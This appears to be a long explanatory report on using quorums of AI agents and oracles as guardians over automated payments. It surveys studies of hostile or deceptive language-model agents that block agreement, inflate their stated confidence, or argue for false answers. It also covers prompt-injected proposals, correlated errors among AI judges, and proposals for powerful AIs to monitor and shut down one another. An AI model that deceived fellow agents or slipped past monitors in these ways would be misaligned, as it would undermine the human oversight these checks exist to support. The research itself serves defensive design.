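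A financial stake does not prove dishonest voting, and UMA's foundation said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. One voter who regularly bet on the disputes he helped decide argued that people with money at stake do better research, while those without it spend "five minutes max" on a case. A stake may improve research, but it also gives voters a reason to ignore what they find. UMA.rocks had removed him from its voting committee in April over allegations of market manipulation, which he denied.

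In October 2026, Polymarket announced a new system that can take outcomes from UMA, Chainlink and other sources, with new markets tentatively starting on November 2, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). Bets on the price of a currency could then use a median of reported prices, but a bet on whether two governments have agreed to something would still need somebody's judgement.

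### When an oracle becomes a guardian

AI agents increasingly make payments themselves, and some ask an oracle whether a payment is legal. Security company Halborn calls these services compliance oracles. They draw on sanctions lists, identity checks and signs of money laundering, and may answer with a risk score or with "permit" or "deny". Halborn warns that agents tend to accept the answer as fact without checking it.

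An oracle that says "permit" or "deny" appears to report a fact, but if the payment agent always obeys, the oracle decides which payments go through. It has become a guardian, whatever its operator calls it. How much power it has depends on what else the network checks:

| How the network uses the oracle's answer | What a corrupt oracle can get approved | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| The guardian compares a price with the oracle's figure and applies its other rules | Overpriced orders within the other limits | Every order, by reporting a very low price |
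| The payment agent needs both "permit" from the oracle and the guardian's signature | Nothing without the guardian | Every payment |
| The payment agent needs only "permit" from the oracle | Any payment | Every payment |

The price oracle in the battery purchase has some of a guardian's power. If it reports $5, the guardian accepts at most $5.50 a battery and refuses every honest order. UMA's voters have more of this power, because Polymarket's contract pays whichever side they choose without checking the outcome any other way.

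A designer can find such hidden guardians by changing only one oracle's answer in a test. If a payment that the network should refuse then goes through, that oracle needs the same protection as the guardian's signing key.

According to Halborn, an attacker could corrupt a compliance oracle by deleting a name from its data, stealing its access keys, or redirecting agents to a fake copy of the service. Taking the oracle offline might also work if agents treat no answer as "permit". Halborn, which sells security advice, gives no example of a real attack of this kind, but price oracles have suffered similar ones.

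The consequences can be hard to undo because a mistaken blockchain payment is final, whereas a mistaken query to an ordinary web service may only return wrong information (Algithami, 2026, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*). Agents also act quickly and may share an oracle. If 40 purchasing networks all trusted the false price of $40 and each bought 200 batteries, they would overpay by $224,000 in total before anyone compared invoices.

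#### Combining compliance oracles

Halborn recommends consulting several compliance oracles. For yes-or-no questions, the median is the majority answer, and it has the same weakness as a median price when honest reporters disagree.

Suppose a government has just imposed sanctions on a seller, and an agent asks seven oracles whether it may pay that seller. Three honest oracles have updated their lists and answer "deny". Two honest oracles have not, and answer "permit". Two corrupt oracles also answer "permit", so the payment passes by four votes to three. Two corrupt oracles are within the limit for seven, but honest oracles gave both answers, so requiring the result to be within the honest range does not rule out "permit".

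Halborn's advice to reject old data would help here, because "deny" wins by three to two if the agent ignores the two outdated lists. The agent would need reliable evidence of each list's age, since a corrupt oracle could misreport its own. Requiring all seven oracles to answer "permit" would also stop the payment, but then any one of them could block every purchase.

Even seven up-to-date oracles could all be wrong if they got the official sanctions list from one supplier that had left out a name. Similarly, one wrong setting caused nine operators to report the price of gold as the price of silver.

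#### Reports that cross a bridge

An oracle also depends on whoever delivers its reports. Suppose 31 reporters agree on a price on one blockchain, and a bridge with Wormhole's quorum of 13 out of 19 guardians carries it to another. If the contract there checks only the bridge's signatures, 13 corrupt guardians can forge any price, even if all 31 reporters are honest. Seven can block every update, so a contract without a limit on the age of its data would keep using an old price.

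The receiving contract could remove the first danger by checking the reporters' own signatures on the price. The bridge's guardians could then delay a report but not forge one. The contract would need an up-to-date list of the reporters' keys, and it should not accept changes to that list on the bridge's signatures alone.

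## Can language-model agents agree when one of them is hostile?

UMA settles disputed questions by a vote of its token holders. A company could instead put such questions to a committee of AI agents that serves as a guardian quorum. In the battery network, seven agents might read each order, discuss it, and release the payment once five approve. They could catch problems that fixed rules miss, such as an order for far more batteries than the company has ever used. But the committee is only useful if it can still reach a decision when one member is trying to prevent it.

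### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests a simple group decision. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has to agree on one of these starting numbers. No agent benefits from a particular number winning. In every round, each agent sends the others a number and a short justification, reads theirs, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when at least two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

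The result is valid if all the honest agents hold the same number at the end and at least one of them started with it.

Berdoz and colleagues first ran 600 games with no hostile agents, using groups of 4, 8 and 16 and two fairly small models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Only 41.6% of the games ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller one in 15.8%, so today's strongest models would probably do better. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16.

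Warning agents about possible traitors also lowered their success rate, even though there were none. Qwen3 14B reached valid agreement in 75.4% of games without the warning and 59.1% with it, and games with the warning took about twice as long. The published prompts show that agents who weren't warned were also told that everyone was honest. That may explain part of the gap, and a company could not truthfully tell a guardian committee the same thing.

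The researchers then added one to four hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones running Qwen3 14B. A single hostile agent made the success rate collapse. The games usually ran out of time and rarely stopped on an invalid result, so the groups lost liveness more than safety. If a fail-closed payment agent depended on such a committee, an attacker could block purchases but would find it harder to steal money.

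That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the hostile agents were told to prevent agreement. None was told to steer the group towards a particular number, as an attacker who wanted a payment approved would do.

The stopping rule also helped the hostile agents. Stopping requires a two-thirds vote, which is eight votes in a group of 11. If three of the 11 are hostile and never vote to stop, all eight honest agents have to do so in the same round, or the game continues.

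### What a simple program could do

The hostile agents in this game had less freedom than the traitors in the Byzantine generals problem, because they had to send the same message to everyone. After one round, all the agents had the same list of numbers. If each agent were an ordinary program that picked the smallest number on the list, a group without hostile members would agree immediately, whatever its size. With hostile members, the honest programs would still agree with one another, but they couldn't be sure that an honest agent had started with the chosen number, since a hostile agent can invent a starting number and otherwise behave exactly like an honest one.

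The difficulty therefore came from how the models chose their next number. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried to correct this with a method from the 1980s. They used 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model, and hostile agents that pushed towards the ends of the range. In their version, any shared number counted as success.

In theory, agents can reach agreement if fewer than a third of them are hostile, so 15 honest agents can cope with up to seven hostile ones. The unaided models often failed well below that limit. In ten games at each setting, they agreed seven times with no hostile agents, once with two and three times with four.

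The correction is a filter that sorts the numbers and removes the most extreme ones before an honest agent sees them. If two agents may be hostile, it removes the two lowest and the two highest, so a list of 0, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 50 becomes 21, 22 and 23. With the filter, the honest agents agreed in all ten games with two hostile agents and in all ten with four. They also agreed in every game where the filter was set for six hostile agents but fewer were present, so the user needs only an upper limit on the number of hostile agents.

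The hostile agents did not know about the filter and proposed the kind of numbers it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a subtler attacker could propose numbers within the range the honest agents propose.

### Six malicious agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reported a result that seems to contradict these failures. Their networks of seven agents kept giving correct answers to school mathematics questions when six of the seven were malicious. The method weights answers by confidence:

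1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score from 0 to 1. In one version the agent states its own confidence. In the other, a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activity, having learned from answers that the researchers had marked right or wrong.
2. Each agent compares its score with those of the agents it is connected to, and adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour.
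3. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only if there is a tie.

Suppose six agents answer 40 with a confidence of 0.6, and one answers 36 with a confidence of 0.9. An ordinary vote would choose 40 by six to one. Under the confidence rule, if all the agents are connected, the six switch to 36 and the group returns 36.

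The group's final answer was right on all ten mathematics questions with the classifier, no matter how the researchers connected the agents, and on nine or ten with self-stated confidence.

The agents labelled malicious were not trying to deceive anyone. They ran a weaker model and received the same instructions as the honest agent. In the version where agents stated their own confidence, they had to assess it honestly. In that version, the honest agent ran GPT-4o mini and the other six ran GPT-3.5 Turbo. When all seven were connected, 70% of their individual answers were right before they exchanged any. Even if the honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right at least about 65% of the time.

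The classifier version was harder because only one agent in seven started with the right answer. Zheng and colleagues had picked questions that separated the stronger model from the weaker one. Finding one correct answer among six mistaken ones is useful, but it is a different problem from resisting six agents that give wrong answers on purpose.

### Questions that agents can check

The type of question may also partly explain why the two studies differ. One of the mathematics problems says that Jerry is twice as old as he was five years ago, and asks how old he will be in three years. Any agent can check that 13 is correct, because Jerry would be 10 now and would have been 5 then. An answer of 11 would make him 8 now and 3 then, and 8 is not twice 3. A single capable honest agent can therefore reject the false answer even if the other six support it.

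In the number game, no number is inherently better than another, so an agent has no correct answer to check its choice against. It can only try to predict what the others will choose, and a hostile agent can keep disrupting those predictions.

Zheng and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. They also tested whether agents would answer harmless questions that might look risky, such as a request for Minnie Mouse's home address. Deciding whether to answer takes judgement, and groups using self-stated confidence got only 20% to 40% of these questions right, compared with 90% to 100% in mathematics. Groups using the classifier answered every question of both kinds correctly. The classifier had learned from labelled examples, so a group may also do well on questions its members can't check if it has other reliable evidence of the answer.

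Comparing the two studies does not show how much the type of question matters, because they used different models and only one included hostile agents. A better test would use both kinds of question with the same agents and the same attacker.

#### Why the generals' rule still holds

The rule that n must be at least 3f + 1 means that when n is smaller, f traitors always have some way to defeat the method. A method can still survive many other attacks, including six agents that make honest mistakes, so neither Zheng and colleagues' result nor any other successful test of this kind refutes the rule. Anand and Pappas found that their filter also kept working beyond the limit, and gave the same explanation.

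The rule also concerns agreement among the honest nodes. When six of seven agents are malicious, the remaining one has no other honest agent to agree with. The generals also cannot check whether "attack" is correct, whereas an agent with a mathematics problem can work out the answer alone.

A guardian committee would face both questions with answers its members can check and questions they can only settle by agreeing. Any member can check that 200 batteries at $12 each cost $2,400, or that the seller is on the approved list. It is harder to check whether the company needs 200 batteries, and choosing between two equally good sellers only requires the members to agree.

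### An agent that lies about its confidence

Confidence weighting gives a hostile agent more power than an ordinary vote would. Suppose six honest agents give the right answer with a confidence of 0.9, and a hostile agent gives a wrong one with a confidence of 1. If the group picks the answer with the highest average confidence, the wrong one wins. Under a 5 of 7 quorum, an attacker would need to control five agents to get the same result.

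Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this attack in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. Most of their groups had four agents running a stronger model, two honest agents running a weaker one, and one hostile agent that sent wrong answers and always claimed complete confidence.

They compared confidence weighting with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which agents ignore the confidence others claim. Each agent uses its own model to score its own answer and every answer it receives. It discards up to three answers that score lower than its own, starting with the worst, then reconsiders its answer in light of the rest. The agents do this for six rounds. They need enough connections that the network does not break into separate groups when each agent ignores three neighbours.

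The table gives the results when all seven agents were connected. The last two columns show how often the majority answer was right.

| Questions | Stronger agents' average accuracy before discussion | Confidence weighting | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems (GPT-4o mini) | 81% | 43% | 80% |
| 30 common-sense questions (GPT-5) | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition (Qwen3 4B Thinking) | 74% | 0% | 77% |
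| HMMT-25, a mathematics competition (GPT-5.6 Sol, with three hostile agents and no weaker ones) | 100% | 10% | 93% |

Confidence weighting had worked when six of the seven models were weak, but here it failed with a single liar, well within the Byzantine generals limit. Using a stronger model did not prevent the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol answered every HMMT question correctly before the discussion, but the liars then persuaded the group to abandon most of the correct answers.

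Self-Anchored Consensus mainly prevented this damage. In these tests, the groups did about as well as their stronger members had alone, and slightly worse on HMMT. The method also takes a lot of computation, because seven agents need 91 model calls to answer one question in six rounds.

The attack was designed to exploit stated confidence, which Self-Anchored Consensus ignores, so against this method the hostile agent was only another source of wrong answers. It did not write persuasive arguments for those answers or hide instructions in them to mislead the models that scored them. Lee and colleagues also note that an agent too confident in its own wrong answer may discard the correct ones.

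### One persuasive agent

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied agents that argue for false answers. In their setup, three agents answer a question, three more write improved answers based on the first three, and a seventh combines these into a final answer. On a test of general questions, a judging model preferred the answers of Llama 3.1 70B alone to those of a reference model 38.1% of the time. It preferred the group's answers 49.2% of the time, but only 37.9% when one of the three improving agents argued for false conclusions. A single deceptive agent therefore cancelled the benefit of using seven.

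The damage was greater in a reading test in which no agent had the whole text. The first six agents each received part of a story, and the last had to answer a multiple-choice question about the story without seeing any of it. An honest group got 92.8% right. With one deceptive agent in the second row, accuracy fell to 44.3%, not far above the 37.9% the last agent scored by guessing without help.

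Wolf and colleagues then removed the deceptive agent's answer and its part of the story. Accuracy rose by about 45 percentage points, even though the group now had less information. If a guardian suspects one of its sources, it may therefore do better to ignore that source than to weigh it against the others.

One defence converts the three answers in the second row into numerical summaries of their meaning, sorts them into two clusters, and discards the smaller one. This restored accuracy in the reading test to 82% and the group's full advantage on general questions. The defence works because two of the three answers are honest, and it would discard the honest answer if two agents told the same lie.

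These models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to persuade. In the MADBench debates, three colluding agents had much less success against GPT-6 Astra.

#### Whether to discuss at all

Discussion can help weak agents much more than strong ones. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, found that Llama 3.1 8B solved 3% of a set of competition problems alone and 54.4% after seeing other agents' answers, while the stronger DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 70% to 72%. Llama changed its decision on 70 of 90 problems and DeepSeek-R1 on 10. An agent that adopts better answers this readily may be just as quick to adopt false ones.

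Agents can change their answers between rounds, so a majority in one round may be gone in the next. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, then 13, 17 and 13 after discussion. Their protocol, Aegean, accepts an answer only when enough agents support it and it has stayed stable over several rounds. Aegean is designed to handle agents that crash or stop responding, and it assumes that none of them lie. A hostile agent could pretend to be convinced, or argue for a false answer until that answer looked stable.

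### Letting software count the votes

A guardian committee does not have to reach agreement by talking. Each agent can judge an order separately, and ordinary software can count the verdicts:

1. Consensus software fixes which order the committee is considering and where it stands in the queue. It runs on at least 3f + 1 machines, so that it can cope with f corrupt ones.
2. Each agent reads the order and signs "approve" or "refuse", without seeing the other agents' verdicts.
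3. The payment agent verifies the signatures and pays if at least five of the seven agents approve before a deadline.

This solves the problem that made the agents fail in the number game. They no longer have to converge, and a missing vote counts as a refusal, so the process always ends. A hostile agent has only one vote, however confident or persuasive it is. Two orders for the same money can't both pass, because the software handles them one at a time and checks the balance each time.

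In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) built a system like this for agents that manage cloud computers. One agent proposes a change, such as opening a firewall, and a varied panel of other agents judges whether it is safe. The judges have no network access and cannot change anything. Each signs its vote together with short codes that identify the proposal, the evidence and the current state of the system, so nobody can reuse the vote for another proposal or later on.

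A separate gate checks the votes and is the only component that can make the change. It also independently determines which judges should have been on the panel, because a corrupt vote counter might otherwise pick only judges likely to approve. For some changes, a specialist such as a security auditor can veto the proposal.

He and Yu tested the system on 500 scenarios. A single judge approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, and the panel approved 0.3%. This is a large improvement, but these figures leave out the ambiguous scenarios, where judges are most likely to disagree. The median delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk.

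#### What counting leaves unsolved

Consensus software can ensure that every machine carries out the same decision, but not that the decision is sensible. In an example from He and Yu, an agent misunderstands a folder name and proposes to delete a database's only usable backups. Without a judge to block the proposal, the software would carry out the deletion on every machine.

The judges can be wrong too. The earlier quorum arithmetic assumed that honest guardians all recognise a bad payment, but language models sometimes miss one. Suppose each honest agent misjudges one order in ten, the agents make their mistakes independently, and five of seven must approve:

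| | No hostile agents | Two hostile agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a bad order passes | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| Chance that the committee blocks a good order | 2.6% | 41% |

Two hostile agents cannot approve a bad order by themselves, but they now need only three of the five honest agents to approve it by mistake. They can damage liveness even more. If they refuse every order, a good one passes only when all five honest agents judge it correctly, which happens 59% of the time (0.9⁵). This partly recreates the deadlock from the number game, except that a blocked order ends in a refusal instead of an endless discussion.

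The chance of a false approval is also higher than the table shows if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Unanimity is therefore weak evidence of a correct answer. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups of some small models confidently agree on false claims, and recommends testing a model on known falsehoods before using it in a group.

A hostile proposer can also mislead several judges at once by hiding instructions in the proposal they all have to read. Because He and Yu's judges have no network access, a central system collects the information they need. If an attacker altered that information, honest judges could approve an unsafe change, much as LayerZero's signing servers approved a transfer that never happened.

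A committee choosing among several answers can score them instead of voting. In Jo and Park's *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), evaluators mark each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. Software combines their marks with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' marks. This limits the influence of extreme marks as long as most evaluators are honest. Lee and colleagues object that the geometric median becomes fragile when honest evaluators give very different marks. A median of oracle prices has the same weakness.

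#### Loopholes in the count

The rules for counting agents' answers need as much care as the agents themselves. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found a loophole in their own protocol, which has ten agents judge whether the evidence supports a claim. Five honest agents answered "insufficient" and three answered "support". Two hostile agents then also answered "support", which tied the vote at five each. The protocol's published tie-breaking rule favoured "support", so it issued a valid certificate for a verdict that most honest agents had rejected.

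Xu and colleagues fixed this by refusing to certify a tie. A larger quorum would also have worked. With ten agents, two of them corrupt, a quorum needs at least seven votes to guarantee that any two quorums share an honest member. Neither verdict had seven votes, so the committee would have had to refer the question to someone else.

Counting verdicts also misses agents that give the right verdict but support it with false reasoning, which can mislead anyone who relies on the explanation later. Xu and colleagues tried to detect such agents by comparing numerical summaries of agents' explanations. When set to flag 5% of honest explanations, this method caught at most 8% of corrupted ones, because honest explanations of the same verdict varied so much that the corrupted ones did not stand out. A simpler comparison of the words in the explanations caught between 38% and 80%.

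Honest explanations became about 20 times more alike when the agents had to follow a stricter format. In the battery network, each agent could fill in a short form naming the seller, the price it relied on and the rule it applied. The payment agent could then compare the form with the order and the oracle's report, and reject any approval based on the wrong price.

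## Do separately built guardians make the same mistakes?

The figures for the seven-agent committee are based on the assumption that the agents make mistakes independently. A company that buys guardians from different suppliers, or has different teams write them, usually hopes that their mistakes will be independent too. If the guardians misjudge the same orders, a quorum gives much less protection than its number of signatures suggests.

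### What a shared cause does to a quorum

Suppose three guardians each misjudge 5% of orders and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that two or more are wrong about the same order is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

Now suppose a tenth of each guardian's errors come from one shared cause, such as an ambiguous rule that all three misread in the same way. All three then fail together on 0.5% of orders. Each guardian also fails independently on about 4.5% of the remaining orders, so two or more are wrong on a further 0.6%. In total, two or more guardians are wrong on about 1.1% of orders.

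Adding guardians reduces only the second part:

| Guardians | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if a tenth of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.09% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.59% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 0.51% |

Adding guardians never brings the last column below 0.5%. In general, if each guardian errs with probability p, and a fraction β of its errors have a cause common to all the guardians, the majority is wrong with probability at least βp.

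Safety engineers call this the beta-factor model, and they often have to estimate β from expert checklists because joint failures are rare. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) applies the model to software and describes a common-cause failure as needing both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that connects the components. For a group of guardians, the cause might be a bug and the coupling mechanism an update that installs it on all of them at once.

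*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a similar limit applies even without a single shared bug, when some common factor, such as the difficulty of a question, makes all the models more likely to err at the same time.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers have long tried to make program failures independent by having separate teams write programs to the same specification, running them all and taking the majority result. They call this N-version programming. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

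Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

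Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

The common faults involved programs from both universities, so being taught together does not explain the overlap. Some students made the same mistake in geometry. If three points lie on a straight line, the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student checked for only one of these. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

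#### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment. They called its development process casual and its 200 acceptance tests too few, and argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs in six languages, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

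Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and voting depends on the failures. The critics had not tested their own programs for independence, and their 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ.

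The best evidence in Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics is a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. The study, in which one of the critics took part, also found that the failures were not independent. A stricter process might still reduce shared failures, but Knight and Leveson knew of no controlled experiment that showed this.

They did not conclude that voting is useless. On average, one of their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, and a group of three failed on 0.004%. That is a large improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the expected rate for a group of three, based on their individual failure counts, would have been only about 0.0001%.

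For the most critical systems, testing can't show that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the failure rates are too low to measure. Critical systems on airliners are allowed to fail at most about once in a billion hours, and one machine would take more than 100,000 years to run that long.

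#### A repeat with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

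Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs computed the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a much smaller one would cover them. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

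Having the programs vote in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the individual failures came from one very bad program, which any two better programs could outvote. The gain would probably be smaller in a group without such an outlier.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models may share mistakes even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, Helm, and how 349 models answered 12,032 questions on another, run by HuggingFace. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On HuggingFace, the figures were 42% and 13%.

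Part of this may be due to unusually tempting wrong answers, which could also mislead people, but the reason makes little difference to a quorum.

On HuggingFace, two models chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they shared a developer and 7.6 points more often if they shared a basic design. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy had a much larger effect there, adding about 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. This means that although better models make fewer mistakes, a larger proportion of those mistakes are shared.

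#### Models as judges

Guardians usually judge other agents' work, so studies of models as judges are a closer comparison. Several of these studies measure the correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4 even a thousand judges are worth at most 2.5.

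Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Together, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. They all gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors were independent, the rate would be about 0.02%. Some of the questions were ambiguous, so a few of these errors may be matters of opinion. But on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

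Newer models are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. By the formula, the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number measures information and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

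### Ways to separate guardians

Buying guardians from different developers is the easiest precaution, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Kohli's test, the correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had models estimate quantities, also found no clear benefit from mixing families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which studied models that check product data, found a larger benefit, with a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Using different developers also protects against a break-in at one of them, though none of these studies tested this.

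The effect of training data is harder to isolate because models from different developers differ in many ways at once. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common-sense questions and found that models trained in different ways had different blind spots. Changing only the random seed used in training seems to do little to make mistakes differ. Hossain and colleagues trained a judge twice with different seeds, and adding the second version was equivalent to adding only 0.11 of an independent judge.

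The case for separate software is better. Voting among separately written programs reduced failures in the 1986 experiment, the NASA study and the repeat with AI agents, though by less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Using different software can also limit the damage from a faulty update. The CrowdStrike outage, for example, did not affect computers running Linux and macOS.

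The Ronin theft is the best evidence for using separate operators, and the KelpDAO theft is the best evidence for using separate data sources. Both show how dangerous it can be for guardians to share an operator or a data source, but neither shows how much a given degree of separation helps.

A different type of check should help most if it uses different evidence. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with two decision models, which pick from a fixed list of answers and write no explanation. The language models repeated 96.0% of one decision model's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's, compared with about half expected if their errors were independent. The human label may have been doubtful in some of these cases. Still, both kinds of model read the same text and applied the same criteria, and they made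 many of the same mistakes despite their different designs.

A spending cap, by contrast, doesn't use the seller's message as input, so nothing in that message can affect the cap. The extra reporter proposed for Wormhole also uses different evidence, checking deposits instead of signatures.

### When a different guardian makes things worse

The most independent guardian available may also be less accurate. Suppose a company has one guardian that misjudges 5% of orders and adds two that each misjudge 20%. Even if all their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 5.6% of orders, slightly more than the first guardian alone. This is mainly because the two new guardians are both wrong on 4% of orders, and the majority is then wrong whatever the first guardian decides. Adding them reduces errors only if each misjudges less than about 19% of orders. If each misjudged 10%, the majority would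 be wrong on only 1.9%.

The company could instead add two more guardians as good as the first but similar to it. If half of each guardian's errors came from a cause shared by all three, the majority would be wrong on 2.7% of orders. The weaker, independent pair would then be better only if each of its guardians erred on fewer than about 12.6% of orders.

Hossain and colleagues found that a mixed panel of models can be less or more accurate than a panel of only the leading ones. On one set of questions, their three leading models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote. A mixed panel of 11, including five much weaker models, was equivalent to more independent judges but reached only 91.5%. On a second set, about safety, the weaker models were closer to the leaders in accuracy, and the mixed panel scored 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the three leading models.

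Large panels often do worse than their best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always pick the right answer. Kohli's panel had nine judges, and for six of them, removing that judge alone made the remaining panel more accurate. A company has to test its guardians on orders with known answers to find out which is best.

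A weak guardian can be more useful if it can veto orders than if it only votes on them. Suppose a bad order has to pass both the guardian that misses 5% of bad orders and an independent one that misses 20%. Only 1% of bad orders then get through. But if the two also wrongly refuse 5% and 20% of good orders, respectively, adding the second guardian raises the share of good orders blocked from 5% to 24%.

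Testing two guardians on the same orders can show how many errors they share. If each misjudges 50 of 1,000 orders and their errors are independent, both should misjudge only two or three of the same orders. If both misjudge the same 25, nearly half of each guardian's errors probably have a common cause.

A small group of guardians can fail together even when the average overlap in errors across all pairs is low. Hossain and colleagues found that removing one such group corrected 104 of the 319 wrong majority decisions on one set of questions. The test orders should also include some written to deceive the guardians, because an attacker with access to similar models can search for an order that all the guardians wrongly approve.

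## Proposals to have powerful AIs guard one another

A company can test its guardians on orders for which its staff can work out the right answers. Such testing becomes harder when the guardians are more capable than the staff. One speculative proposal for that situation is to build several extremely powerful AI guardians and have them monitor and stop one another.

Separate organisations would train the guardians, using different designs and training methods, and would keep them roughly equal in ability. Any major action would need the agreement of several guardians. If one began to act dangerously, the others could isolate it or shut it down.

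Much of the worry about advanced AI is that a single misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers never intended, could become too powerful for anyone to stop. The usual remedy is to give the system the right goals. The mutual-guardian proposal instead treats the danger as a concentration of power and divides authority among the guardians, as constitutions divide it among branches of government. This could work even if some guardians had bad goals, provided that a majority never pursued a harmful plan together.

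Biology and economics offer some support for dispersing power. An organism survives the death of any one cell, and its immune system attacks cells that grow out of control. During the early Covid lockdowns, shops still had food because many people and companies adapted separately. Dispersing power is usually slower and takes more resources, but the obvious alternative, a single AI that polices all the others, works only if its developer can give it the right goals and wants it to do this job.

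The proposal depends on four assumptions: the guardians do not share a flaw, they do not collude, none of them can overpower the rest, and people can tell which one to believe when the guardians disagree.

### Flaws in common

In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), John Wentworth compares having one AI oversee another with asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla, an image from a comic essay by James Mickens. He argues that any such plan will go wrong in some unforeseen way, and that people won't be able to recover. They use an AI overseer because they can't spot the problems themselves, so they may not notice when the overseer fails.

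Several readers objected that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. One reply in the discussion of *Godzilla Strategies* makes the point with probabilities. If an AI fails with probability p, and its guardian misses a fraction m of those failures, the chance of an undetected failure is

pm.

If an AI fails 1% of the time and its guardian misses 10% of those failures, the chance of an uncaught failure is 0.1%. But m must be the guardian's miss rate on the failures that actually occur. If the guardian has the same blind spots as the AI and misses 80% of its failures, the chance is 0.8%, only slightly lower than the 1% without a guardian.

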